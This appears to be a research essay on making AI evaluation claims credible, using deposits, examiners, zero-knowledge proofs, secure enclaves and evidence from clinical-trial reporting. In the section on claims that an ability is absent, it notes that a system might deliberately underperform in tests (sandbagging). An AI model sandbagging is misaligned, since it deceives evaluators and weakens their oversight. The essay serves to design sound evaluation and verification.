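Disputes are also becoming more frequent. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counted 230 disputed contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

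Rules written in advance still need interpretation. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that market creators had issued. When matched to the requests they affected, 83% came after the request for an answer was created but before anyone had proposed one. This shows how often the original wording was incomplete, but not that the creators were reacting to results, since many requests are created long before the event. The terms of a deposit on an evaluation should name the person who can clarify them and the last day for doing so, preferably before testing starts.

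### Naming an examiner in advance

A public vote is especially unsuitable for a sealed report. Voters would have to read the working attacks to judge whether the test was adequate, and thousands of anonymous token holders cannot keep those attacks secret. A named examiner can sign a confidentiality agreement, question the developer's staff and publish reasons that omit the dangerous details. The examiner can also take longer than two days, the length of UMA's longest challenge window. This matters because experts needed weeks to judge the first AI proofs in First Proof.

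Existing systems are adding people with similar powers. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, settles disputes itself under rules filed with a federal regulator, The Defiant reports. Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote for routine disputes but letting anyone put down a deposit to appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can slash corrupt voters. In a newer UMA contract for Polymarket, only a "trusted resolver" can record a final outcome, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*. Polymarket's next version can instead use an automatic source for questions that a price feed can answer, CoinGape's *Polymarket Unveils Protocol V2* reports.

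A single examiner may be biased or simply wrong. Suppose each examiner recognizes 70% of false reports and wrongly condemns 10% of true ones. With the developer's earlier figures, and leaving out fees, the agreement could use these rules:

| Who has to find a breach | False reports caught | True reports condemned | Usable deposits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 70% | 10% | 27 to 71 |
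| Two of three examiners | 78% | 2.8% | 24 to 147 |
| All three examiners | 34% | 0.1% | 52 to 244 |

A majority vote of three examiners penalizes fewer honest developers and misses fewer liars than a single examiner does. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates mistakes against honest developers, but two out of three liars keep their deposits. These figures assume that the examiners err independently, which is doubtful if they all read the same misleading logs or trained in the same laboratory.

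A panel that decides by majority costs more to bribe than a single examiner, and publishing the members' names and imposing criminal penalties for bribery raise the cost further. The parties should appoint the panel before testing starts, because after a bad result the developer would look for lenient members.

### Claims that something is absent

The most reassuring safety claims are often negative, such as "we found no dangerous ability". Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may struggle to produce credible evidence that it lacks one. For example, no number of failed attempts can prove that a system cannot break into a network, though a single success would disprove it.

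Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the system's success rate were 1%, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if the rate were 0.1%, it would happen 74% of the time, and a criminal who made 5,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator's figures also don't measure how the system would perform with a better prompt or a tool that the evaluator never tried, and a system might deliberately perform badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

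How much credibility a deposit adds depends on the exact wording of the claim it supports. "We found no dangerous ability" remains true when somebody else finds one, and it is easiest to say after hardly looking, so a lazy evaluator could say it without risking the deposit. The deposit has to support either a claim about the system, which a demonstration can refute, or a detailed claim about the search, which an examiner can check.

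An evaluator who stakes a deposit on the claim that a system lacks an ability has a reason to search for that ability thoroughly. Suppose that when a search finds nothing, the chance that somebody will demonstrate the ability within a year is 40% if the search was lazy and 10% if it was thorough. With $1 million at stake, a thorough search cuts the expected loss from $400,000 to $100,000. But an expected loss of $100,000 may still deter a thorough evaluator from making any claim. The deposit should expire on a fixed date, because other people will keep inventing better ways to draw out hidden abilities. Challengers should demonstrate a success privately to the examiner, because otherwise the scheme would reward them for publishing attacks.

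Alternatively, the evaluator could stake its deposit on a record of what it did. For example, it might state that three specialists each spent 40 hours using listed tools, and that all 500 attempts failed. A careful evaluator would then keep its deposit if someone later discovered something that nobody could have expected it to find, but it would have no reason to do more than the minimum it listed. An examiner would also have to decide whether that minimum was enough, so the terms should set the minimum before the work begins.

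Harack and colleagues describe three ways arms inspectors and other verifiers handle negative claims, and an evaluation can use all of them. Inspectors start from what a party has declared, look separately for omissions, and account for the use of a limited resource, such as computing power. If an evaluator rented 1,000 hours of computer time and its logs account for 970, at most 30 hours on those machines could have gone to unreported runs. This accounting cannot show whether the 970 hours were used for sensible attempts, and the evaluator may have used other machines.

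### Honest errors and lies

A false report can come from a scoring mistake as well as from a lie. To tell which, an examiner has to compare what the developer knew in March with what it wrote. This is easier if the developer committed to its raw logs along with the report. If the logs show fourteen successes and the report lists four, the developer probably either miscounted or deliberately changed the number, and earlier drafts and messages may show which. If the logs and report agree but a rerun gives a much higher figure, the problem may be how the developer set up the test.

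The direction of the errors is further evidence of whether they were honest. If an honest mistake were equally likely to help or hurt the claimant, five mistakes would all help it only 3% of the time. This figure overstates the case against the claimant, because even honest people recheck disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones.

The agreement could require proof of intent before the developer loses anything. In the earlier example, examiners caught 20% of false reports and wrongly condemned 2% of true ones, which made deposits between $83 million and $167 million workable. If they could prove intent in only a third of the cases they caught, but no longer condemned any honest developer, the workable range would be about $188 million to $250 million. Honest developers would accept larger deposits because they would no longer forfeit them by mistake, and deterring liars would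 require larger deposits because fewer liars would be punished.

Graded penalties partly avoid that problem. The developer might lose a tenth of the deposit for a serious error, whatever the cause, and all of it for invented data. It could keep more of its money if it reported the error before anyone challenged the report. This discount should be modest, because otherwise a liar could benefit from a false report for months and then announce a mistake when an examination seemed likely. A developer that corrected its report from four successes to fourteen in August would already have had five months of sales based on the lower figure.

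## Can a finding be proved without being revealed?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a claimant show that a sealed message has a certain property without opening the message to the audience or an examiner. The claimant first commits to the message, then proves a statement about that message. In March, the developer could prove that the count in its sealed report is below the danger level of ten, while keeping both the count and the attacks secret.

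### Proving a statement about a sealed number

Suppose the developer has sealed its count of four in a Pedersen commitment. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. The developer can use this to prove that its count is at most 7:

1. It writes the count in binary, as 100, and publishes separate commitments *C*₂, *C*₁ and *C*₀ to the three digits.
2. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1.
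3. Readers compute *C*₀ × *C*₁² × *C*₂⁴. This is a commitment to a three-digit binary number, which cannot exceed 7.
4. The developer publishes the difference between the nonces of this commitment and the March one. If both contain the same number, dividing one by the other leaves only *h* raised to that difference.

Step 2 is the hard one. A commitment to 0 is *h*^*r*, and a commitment to 1 becomes *h*^*r* after dividing by *g*, so the developer has to show that it knows the exponent *r* for either *C* or *C*/*g* without revealing which.

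To prove that it knows the *r* in *A* = *h*^*r*, the developer picks a random number *k* and publishes *a* = *h*^*k*. A reader replies with a random challenge *e*. The developer answers with *z* = *k* + *er*, and the reader checks that *h*^*z* = *a* × *A*^*e*. The answer doesn't reveal *r*, because *k* masks it. Someone who doesn't know *r* can pass only by guessing *e* in advance, choosing *z*, and publishing *a* = *h*^*z* / *A*^*e*.

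For a digit, the developer works backwards for the false value and follows the normal steps for the true one. The two challenges must add up to the reader's, so the developer can choose only one in advance. In the small group used earlier, *g* = 2, *h* = 3, numbers are remainders after dividing by 23, and exponents are remainders after dividing by 11. If the digit is 1 and *r* = 9, then *C* = 13 and *C*/*g* = 18.

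- For 13, the false value, the developer chooses the challenge 4 and the answer 2, and works backwards to *a* = 12.
- For 18, it picks *k* = 10 and publishes 3^10, which leaves 8.
- The reader sends the challenge 6. The second challenge must therefore be 2, and the answer is 10 + 2 × 9 = 28, which leaves 6.
- The reader checks that 3^2 and 12 × 13^4 both leave 9, and that 3^6 and 8 × 18^2 both leave 16.

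The two calculations look alike, so the reader can't tell which one the developer did backwards. A developer that had sealed a 2 as a "digit" would have to guess the reader's challenge, with a 1 in 11 chance of success here and practically none in a full-sized group. The reader doesn't have to take part, because the developer can use a hash of its published numbers as the challenge, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

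Like an opened commitment, the proof doesn't show that the developer counted honestly.

*Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) applies the same pattern to the rules of auctions and negotiations. An organiser normally publishes its rules to make them credible, but this may reveal its costs or aims. In the paper's scheme, the organiser instead publishes a commitment to the rules and proves that they have a promised property, such as giving participants no reason to misstate what they would pay. After everyone has acted, the organiser announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the hidden rules. For example, a seller could commit to a minimum price of $70. If a buyer offers $60, the seller refuses and proves that the hidden price is above $60 without revealing how far above.

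An evaluator could likewise commit to a scoring rule without revealing it, so that developers couldn't train for it, then prove that each published grade followed from the rule. Neither the seller nor the evaluator needs an intermediary or ever has to open the commitment. But an organiser that dislikes the outcome can refuse to produce the last proof, so it may still need to put down a deposit.

### Google's sealed circuits

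Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems use elliptic-curve cryptography. Its security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to find, and so does the binding property of Pedersen commitments. A large enough quantum computer could find these logarithms with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one, so people planning defences rely on estimates of how large it would have to be.

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to carry out the attack with about a tenth of the resources. Gidney (2026) recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had published similar improvements before, but this time people objected that some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time if quantum computers arrived within a few years, and that the details could help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish a proof that there were circuits, or sequences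 of quantum operations, for the attack.

Google could have announced the figures alone, but Babbush and Neven (2026) argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unsupported estimate can itself harm a cryptocurrency, whose value depends on public confidence. In the full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claim to have two circuits. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected quantum bits) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimate that either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, and that a machine prepared in advance could break a key in about nine minutes.

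To produce the proof, they wrote a checking program that takes a secret circuit and does four things:

1. It publishes a hash of the circuit, which serves as the commitment.
2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the contents of the circuit.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks the answers.
4. It counts the qubits and operations, and fails if they exceed the stated limits.

They ran the program inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program on secret data and produces a proof that the program ran as written. Simulating a quantum computer is normally too hard for an ordinary computer, but these circuits use a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate.

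Google could not choose easy test inputs because they were derived from the circuit, so any change to the circuit changed the tests. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99^9,024, or about one in 2^130. So many tests are needed because a cheat could keep making trivial changes to a bad circuit and privately testing each version until one passed. With only 100 tests, a circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass 37% of the time, so a few attempts would be enough.

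### From the proof to the headline figures

The proof covers one part of the attack, the addition of two points on the elliptic curve. This is the most expensive step, and the attack repeats it many times. Babbush and colleagues calculate the gates needed for the whole attack as

(*P* + 3 × 2^*w*) × (2*n*/*w* − 4),

where *P* is the number of gates in one addition, *n* is the key length of 256 bits, and *w* is the number of bits that each addition handles, here 16. That makes 28 additions, each with 196,608 extra gates for looking up values in a table. The attack also needs 16 extra qubits.

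| | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limits for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
| Calculated for the whole attack | 1,191 qubits, 81 million gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million gates |
| Published claim | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

The published claims are therefore a little more cautious than the calculation requires. But the proof does not cover the calculation, so readers have to accept it separately. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* also points out that the paper does not fully analyse how errors in a single addition could build up over 28 additions. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits depends on hardware assumptions that nobody has yet met at that scale.

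Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm, nevertheless advised its clients to design new systems to resist quantum attacks. Preparing too early would mean some unnecessary engineering work, but waiting too long could expose secrets permanently. An audience can reasonably act on an incomplete proof when wrongly believing it would do much less harm than wrongly dismissing it.

Babbush and colleagues also note that the proof's security relies on elliptic curves, so a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge one like it. A reliable record of the proof's date would then matter, because a proof published before such computers existed could not have been forged that way.

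### A forged proof with better figures

About two weeks after Google's announcement, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a proof of a quantum circuit that did not exist. According to the proof, the circuit had 1,164 qubits, no Toffoli gates, and fewer than half as many operations as Google's limit. Trail of Bits had found errors in Google's checking program, which failed to count some operations and accepted others that no quantum computer can perform. The file the firm submitted contained about six million Toffoli gates.

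The forgery passed Google's verification software and was cryptographically indistinguishable from a genuine proof. A count of zero gates would have made experts suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have forged a more plausible number. Trail of Bits didn't need to break the proof system. The system correctly certified that Google's program had accepted a file, but the program should have rejected it.

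Google corrected the program, and on 15 April Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper. Trail of Bits said the errors did not affect Google's scientific claims. The forgery showed that someone without a good circuit could obtain a proof, but not that Google lacked such a circuit.

In the revision, Google also changed how it computed the hashes of its two circuits, so the published hashes changed. Babbush and colleagues say that the circuits stayed the same and that readers can still verify the old hashes with the old software. Without the circuits, a reader cannot confirm from the hashes alone that an old one and a new one belong to the same circuit. A claimant can avoid this problem by settling on the exact file and hashing method before committing.

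An audience should trust such a proof less than the one-in-2^130 figure suggests. Suppose they initially see a 70% chance that a claimant has the circuit, and that 5% of claimants without one could find a programming error and would use it. By the earlier formula for announcements, the chance after seeing the proof is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05), or about 98%. Almost all of the remaining 2% comes from possible errors in the software. Another careful review of the program could reduce it, but running more than 9,024 tests would not.

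Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and instructions for generating proofs. A claimant that hides its finding should therefore publish the program that checks it.

### How long the circuits stayed secret

Two months later, on 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits similar in size to the ones Google had kept secret. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's circuits. Schrottenloher released his code and tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs. To run faster, his simulation replaces standard arithmetic components with ordinary arithmetic instead of following every gate. Google's proof covered a more detailed simulation, but anyone can inspect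 and improve Schrottenloher's design.

Others soon improved on such designs. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to reduce the resources needed for the same calculation. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (September 2026), Long, Pender and colleagues presented circuits from the competition that fell below the limits for Google's low-gate version. They tested three circuits on 100,000 new inputs. But they did not claim a strict improvement, because they and Google had counted resources and established correctness differently.

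Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, Google had published a space-saving technique for multiplication as part of work on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the step that uses the most resources in point addition, so anyone who read both papers could work out the main idea, as Schrottenloher did.

Gidney gives three reasons why zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to share such research. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and because quantum computing is a small field, the publicity could multiply the number of people working on it. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Finally, criminals and governments learn from the proof whom to threaten if they want the details. He concludes that the benefits are negligible and that researchers should publish openly.

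His first two objections apply to ideas that others can discover for themselves. But outsiders can't independently discover that a particular developer's system completed four tasks in March, because the evidence is in the developer's logs. The attacks in the report are more like Google's circuits, since other people can search the same software for flaws. Even a short delay can be useful if software makers need only two months for repairs. Google's circuits were different because replacing the cryptography in use around the world will take years.

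Trail of Bits adds that a proof can show that a repair is urgent but can't provide the technical details that help defenders. It recommends full disclosure after an embargo, so the claimant still has to open its commitment.

### Proofs of test scores

A program can also check a score on a fixed set of questions. In South and colleagues' 2024 method, the developer commits to the model's weights, the internal parameters that determine its behaviour, and then proves that a model with those weights achieved the stated score, without publishing the weights. Later answers could come with proofs tied to the same commitment, so customers would know they were using the tested model.

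The main obstacle is the amount of calculation. Google's proof covered a program that ran for billions of steps, whereas a language model with 10 billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations for every word or part of a word it writes. Proof systems designed for such models reduce the work. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 passes would take about five days, which is practical for a set of short questions. The developer's 100 tasks are much harder to cover, because the system acts over many steps and the computers it attacks send back responses. The proof would have to include those computers, or readers would have to trust a recording of what they sent.

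A correct proof can still support a misleading score. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions, or it may prove only its best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top score. A proof of that score would have been valid even if nobody knew about the other 26 versions.

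Even an honest score on secret questions may not predict how a system will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting.

### Secure enclaves

An evaluator who wants to keep the questions from the developer needs a place to run the test where neither side can see the other's secrets. A secure enclave provides one using special hardware instead of a mathematical proof. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates at the start and destroys at the end. It also produces an attestation, which is a hash of the software it is running, signed with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built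 into the chip.

Before sending any private data, each party compares the hash in the attestation with the hash of the software it agreed to. This check is useful only if the party knows which program produces that hash. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can build an identical file from it. Each party also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that a dishonest host cannot reuse an old attestation.

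The parties then upload the encrypted model and questions. Nothing runs until both have approved the code, so the evaluator knows every time the test uses its questions. One party hosts the enclave and can switch it off but has no other special powers.

For a simple calculation, both sides could read all the code before approving it, but AI companies want to hide parts of theirs. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out some lines, provided that the enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only approved functions. Approved functions can add or multiply numbers, for example, but can't send the questions over the internet.

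### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced the first use of this method on a leading company's private model. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested an earlier version of the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at risk.

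In the new pilot, outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore. The tests ran on an Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud, using PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses.

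Trask and colleagues report findings about the method but give no scores for the model. They say the method adds less than 5% to the computing needed. The main difficulty was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Larger models will need many linked processors, which the pilot did not test.

They also admit three weaknesses. First, some of Gemini's code remained closed to both inspection and the automatic check, because Google could not rewrite Gemini to use only public components without a major engineering effort. AVERI knew and accepted this. Second, outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

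These weaknesses matter more because Google both hosted the enclave and owned the model, and the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. The evaluators would have had little need for the enclave if they had trusted Google completely, yet they had to trust it for the attestation and some of the code. The pilot still made accidental leaks much less likely, and such leaks may be more common than deliberate theft. Hosting the enclave with a second cloud company, or having an independent service verify the attestation, would reduce the reliance on Google.

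The hardware is another possible weakness, because anyone who extracts a chip's secret keys can sign false attestations. The academic attack *TEE.fail* (2025) recovered such keys from fully updated Intel machines by tapping the connection to their memory. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud company has to the machines it runs.

### What each method leaves to trust

| | Google's circuit proof | Proof of a test score | Double-blind pilot |
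|---|---|---|---|
| What it supports | A sealed circuit adds points correctly on at least 99% of inputs, within stated limits | A model with sealed weights got this score on these questions | The approved software ran on the model and the prompts |
| Code | Google's checking program and SP1 | The scoring program and the proof system | The enclave's software, including parts of Gemini that outsiders could not inspect |
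| Hardware | None | None | Chips from Intel and Nvidia |
| Tested model is the deployed one | Does not apply | Needs further proofs for later answers | Needs a separate attestation from the public service |

The last row matters most to customers, who need to know they are using the version the evaluator tested. Some cloud services already offer part of a remedy. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a service inside protected hardware with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software around it and its standing instructions. If an evaluator published the hash of the model it tested, customers of such a service could check that the hash was on the approved list. The standing instructions have to match as well, because they can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

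### When a proof can replace a deposit

A proof can replace a deposit against lying when a program can check the whole claim. A company without the right circuit can't produce a proof, so it can't profit from a false claim. An honest company doesn't have to lock up money or fear an examiner's mistake.

Money can still help test the checking program. Google could have offered a reward to anyone who obtained a proof for an invalid circuit. The winner would publish the file, and experts could see that it broke the rules. Trail of Bits did this work without a reward, but a little-known evaluator with a less dramatic result may not attract volunteers.

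Other breaches still require a deposit. A proof made in March cannot show that the developer will open its report in September or keep selling the same version of its system. A proof about sealed logs also cannot show that the logs record what happened, unless trusted hardware produced them during the test.

The developer can combine the methods. Suppose an outside evaluator supplies the tasks, and an enclave runs the test in March and signs the count of four together with a hash of the logs. If the audience trusts the enclave and the evaluator confirms that there was only one run, the deposit only has to make the developer open the logs by 30 September, since it no longer has to deter a false count. If keeping the logs closed would be worth $2 million to the developer, a deposit of about $2 million is enough, because everyone would notice a missed deadline. Without the enclave, the developer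 needed a deposit of more than $83 million to be believed.

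## Do people and firms behave as the schemes assume?

Commitment and deposit schemes assume that people react in particular ways to silence, deadlines and the prospect of losing money. If people react differently, a scheme can fail even when its cryptography is perfect.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The audience reads silence as bad news | A claimant with a bad result does better to keep it sealed |
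| The claimant weighs expected gains against expected losses | A larger deposit or a stricter examiner may not change what it does |
| The claimant can pay | The threatened loss stops at what the claimant owns |
| Nobody bribes the judge or the challenger | A liar can keep its gain for the price of a bribe |
| Somebody has a reason to check | Lies go undetected, and a deposit big enough to deter them drives honest claimants away |
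| Taking part is worthwhile for honest claimants | They stay out, and the audience cannot tell them from claimants with something to hide |

Experimental evidence is weakest on bribery and the ability to pay, because the experimenters usually supply the money and have a computer judge the claims. The evidence on the other four assumptions is better, though it comes mostly from small games and from medicine.

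### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence in a two-player game. The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when their guess is closer to the number, and senders earn more when the guess is higher.

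If receivers assumed the worst, every sender with a number above 1 would show it. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were too trusting when they saw no number. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. The senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely matched how much they hid, so many senders had correctly judged that hiding a low number would benefit them.

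The receivers knew that a number existed in every round, so Dye's model, in which receivers are unsure whether there is anything to disclose, can't explain their error. Many remained too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. An AI developer's customers seldom get that feedback, because developers usually don't release a report they have withheld.

A few trusting readers are enough to stop unravelling. Take the earlier safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and suppose that a fraction *k* of the audience rates every silent developer at 50. The rest correctly rate it at *T*/2, where *T* is the score below which developers hide. A developer that cares about its average rating is indifferent at

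*T* = 50*k* + (1 − *k*)*T*/2, so *T* = 100*k* / (1 + *k*).

Developers hide every score below 20 if a quarter of the audience is trusting, and every score below 33 if half is. A deposit can make up for the missing scepticism. If a developer that leaves its report sealed forfeits a deposit worth 50*k* points, where *k* is the trusting share of the audience, even a developer with a score of 0 gains nothing by hiding it. When *k* is a quarter, that deposit is worth 12.5 points.

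Regulators and large investors have more experience than laboratory players and may be harder to fool. For everyone else, a column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, advises governments to help customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator could do this by publishing a list of overdue commitments and what earlier late reports contained.

### Clinical trials and unused fines

American law on clinical trials is the closest large-scale example of a rule that makes parties register and report their results or pay a fine. A 2007 act requires the people responsible for most trials of drugs and medical devices to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and to post summary results within about a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rule. According to an FDA slide presentation, a party that fails to correct a violation within 30 days of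 a formal notice faces fines of up to $10,000 a day until it does. At that rate, a year's delay would cost $3.65 million. The party can also lose grants or face prosecution.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total. An FDA review announced in April 2026 found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that were probably legally required to report, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The two reviews may have used different criteria for which trials had to report, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of improvement.

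On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) that these were reminders, not formal notices. TranspariMED (2026), which campaigns for the publication of trial results, believes that most of the institutions had never heard from the FDA about this duty before.

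The FDA had hardly used its enforcement powers. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counts 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and eight formal notices since 2021. At that pace, the FDA would need more than 120 years to send all 2,200 parties a preliminary notice. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that, as of April, the agency had never collected a cash penalty. In October it sent notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

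Companies usually comply when they receive a notice, so the lack of fines doesn't prove that the threat is useless. Ocugen posted the results of its dry-eye drug trial within the 30 days allowed, even though the drug had failed to meet the trial's main goals. Acceleron had published the results of a trial of an abandoned cancer drug behind a paywall in 2019, but added them to the public website only after the FDA threatened it with a fine in 2021. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, also found that formal notices were highly successful.

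But a company that waits for a notice and then posts within 30 days pays nothing. The expected fine for being late is therefore zero, whatever the daily rate, so a company that cares only about money has no reason to report before the FDA writes. With a deposit, a company that missed the deadline would lose money without any official having to start a case. The rules would still have to cover borderline cases, since some parties that received the March reminders had submitted results that had not yet passed the website's quality review.

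*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* concludes that mandates to report results seem to help even when nobody enforces a financial penalty. The paper followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 and found summary results on the website for 46%, compared with 77% for trials under a legal or funding mandate. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so the mandate may not account for the whole gap.

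In a starker comparison, thirty British universities had posted no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 89.6% of their due trials in October 2020, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Almost none of these trials were then thought to fall under the American law, although a court had ruled that February that the law also covered older trials. Some results may have appeared elsewhere, such as in journals.

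Compliance was highest where companies needed something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 of the later ones. Among trials without a positive result, 10 of the 29 earlier ones had gone unpublished, compared with none of the six later ones. Companies that apply for approval must certify that they have met the reporting duty, and the regulator already knows about the trials in their applications. The sample is small and leaves out abandoned drugs such as Acceleron's, for which a company has less to gain from pleasing the regulator.

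These records also suggest that parties do not always stay silent out of calculation. Before the law, companies left unfavourable trials unpublished and published every favourable one, which looks like calculation. Yet DeVito and colleagues found that companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which have less money at stake in the results, and that sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few. Neglect or understaffing probably explains many missing results, so a reader who treats every one as bad news will sometimes be wrong. A reminder a month before the deadline might recover more results from a university than a large fine would.

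The records show that people will check for missing results when checking takes little effort. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a public tracker that lists overdue trials by sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. It says in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* that it does this because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The tracker can list only registered trials, and it can't show whether a posted result is accurate.

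### Deposits behind public claims

Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, and colleagues have proposed truth warrants, which are deposits that back ordinary public statements. As R Street Institute's *Free-Market Solutions to Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* describes them, a person who posts a factual claim would put money at risk for a limited time, and a reader could pay a modest fee to challenge the claim before a jury. If the jury found the claim true, the person who posted it would get the money back.

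*Truth warrants* (Nichols, 2025) tested a simplified version in three preregistered experiments with 5,277 participants. In the first, 1,490 social media users saw 20 news headlines, some true and some false. To imitate social media, the experiment paid them 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and charged them 5 cents for sharing a dull one, whether or not it was true. One group could only choose whether to share. Another could also label a headline as true at no cost. A third could attach a warrant, which paid 10 cents if the headline was true and cost 10 cents if it was false.

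| Group | Change in true headlines shared | Change in false headlines shared | True headlines shared for each false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | – | 0.78 |
| Free label | +10 points | no detectable change | 1.00 |
| Warrant | +24 points | −8 points | 1.64 |

The changes are in percentage points relative to the group with no label. A free reminder about accuracy made people share more true headlines, but only the warrant also reduced the sharing of false ones.

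The participants did not simply maximize their earnings. In both groups that could vouch for headlines, sharing an interesting false headline without vouching for it earned 5 cents. Out of five such headlines, people with the free label shared an average of 1.95 this way, and people with warrants shared 1.40. Nichols suggests that having money at stake on some claims made people more careful about others. If so, a deposit on one report might improve a developer's other statements too, although a company's lawyers may be less easily influenced than participants with a few cents at stake.

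These warrants paid better than a deposit would have. Someone who was 60% sure that a headline was true gained 2 cents on average by warranting it. A deposit is at best returned, so the same person would have lost 4 cents on average and needed another reason to take part, such as winning readers' trust. The experiment's software also had a record of which headlines were true, so it caught every false claim and never penalized a true one.

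A later experiment with 1,784 people added a group that earned nothing for sharing. People with warrants shared more true headlines than that group, by 27 percentage points, but also more false ones, by 16 points. The warrants reduced false sharing only relative to people who were paid to share interesting headlines. They partly offset an existing bad incentive, and developers with products to sell also have a bad incentive.

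Nichols also measured what readers believed, in an experiment where 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. True headlines scored 5.05 without a label and 5.41 with a warrant. But a warrant also raised the rating of false headlines by about 0.3, as much as a free label did. Any signal that readers have reason to trust makes the false claims that carry it more convincing, so a deposit that liars are willing to post can do harm.

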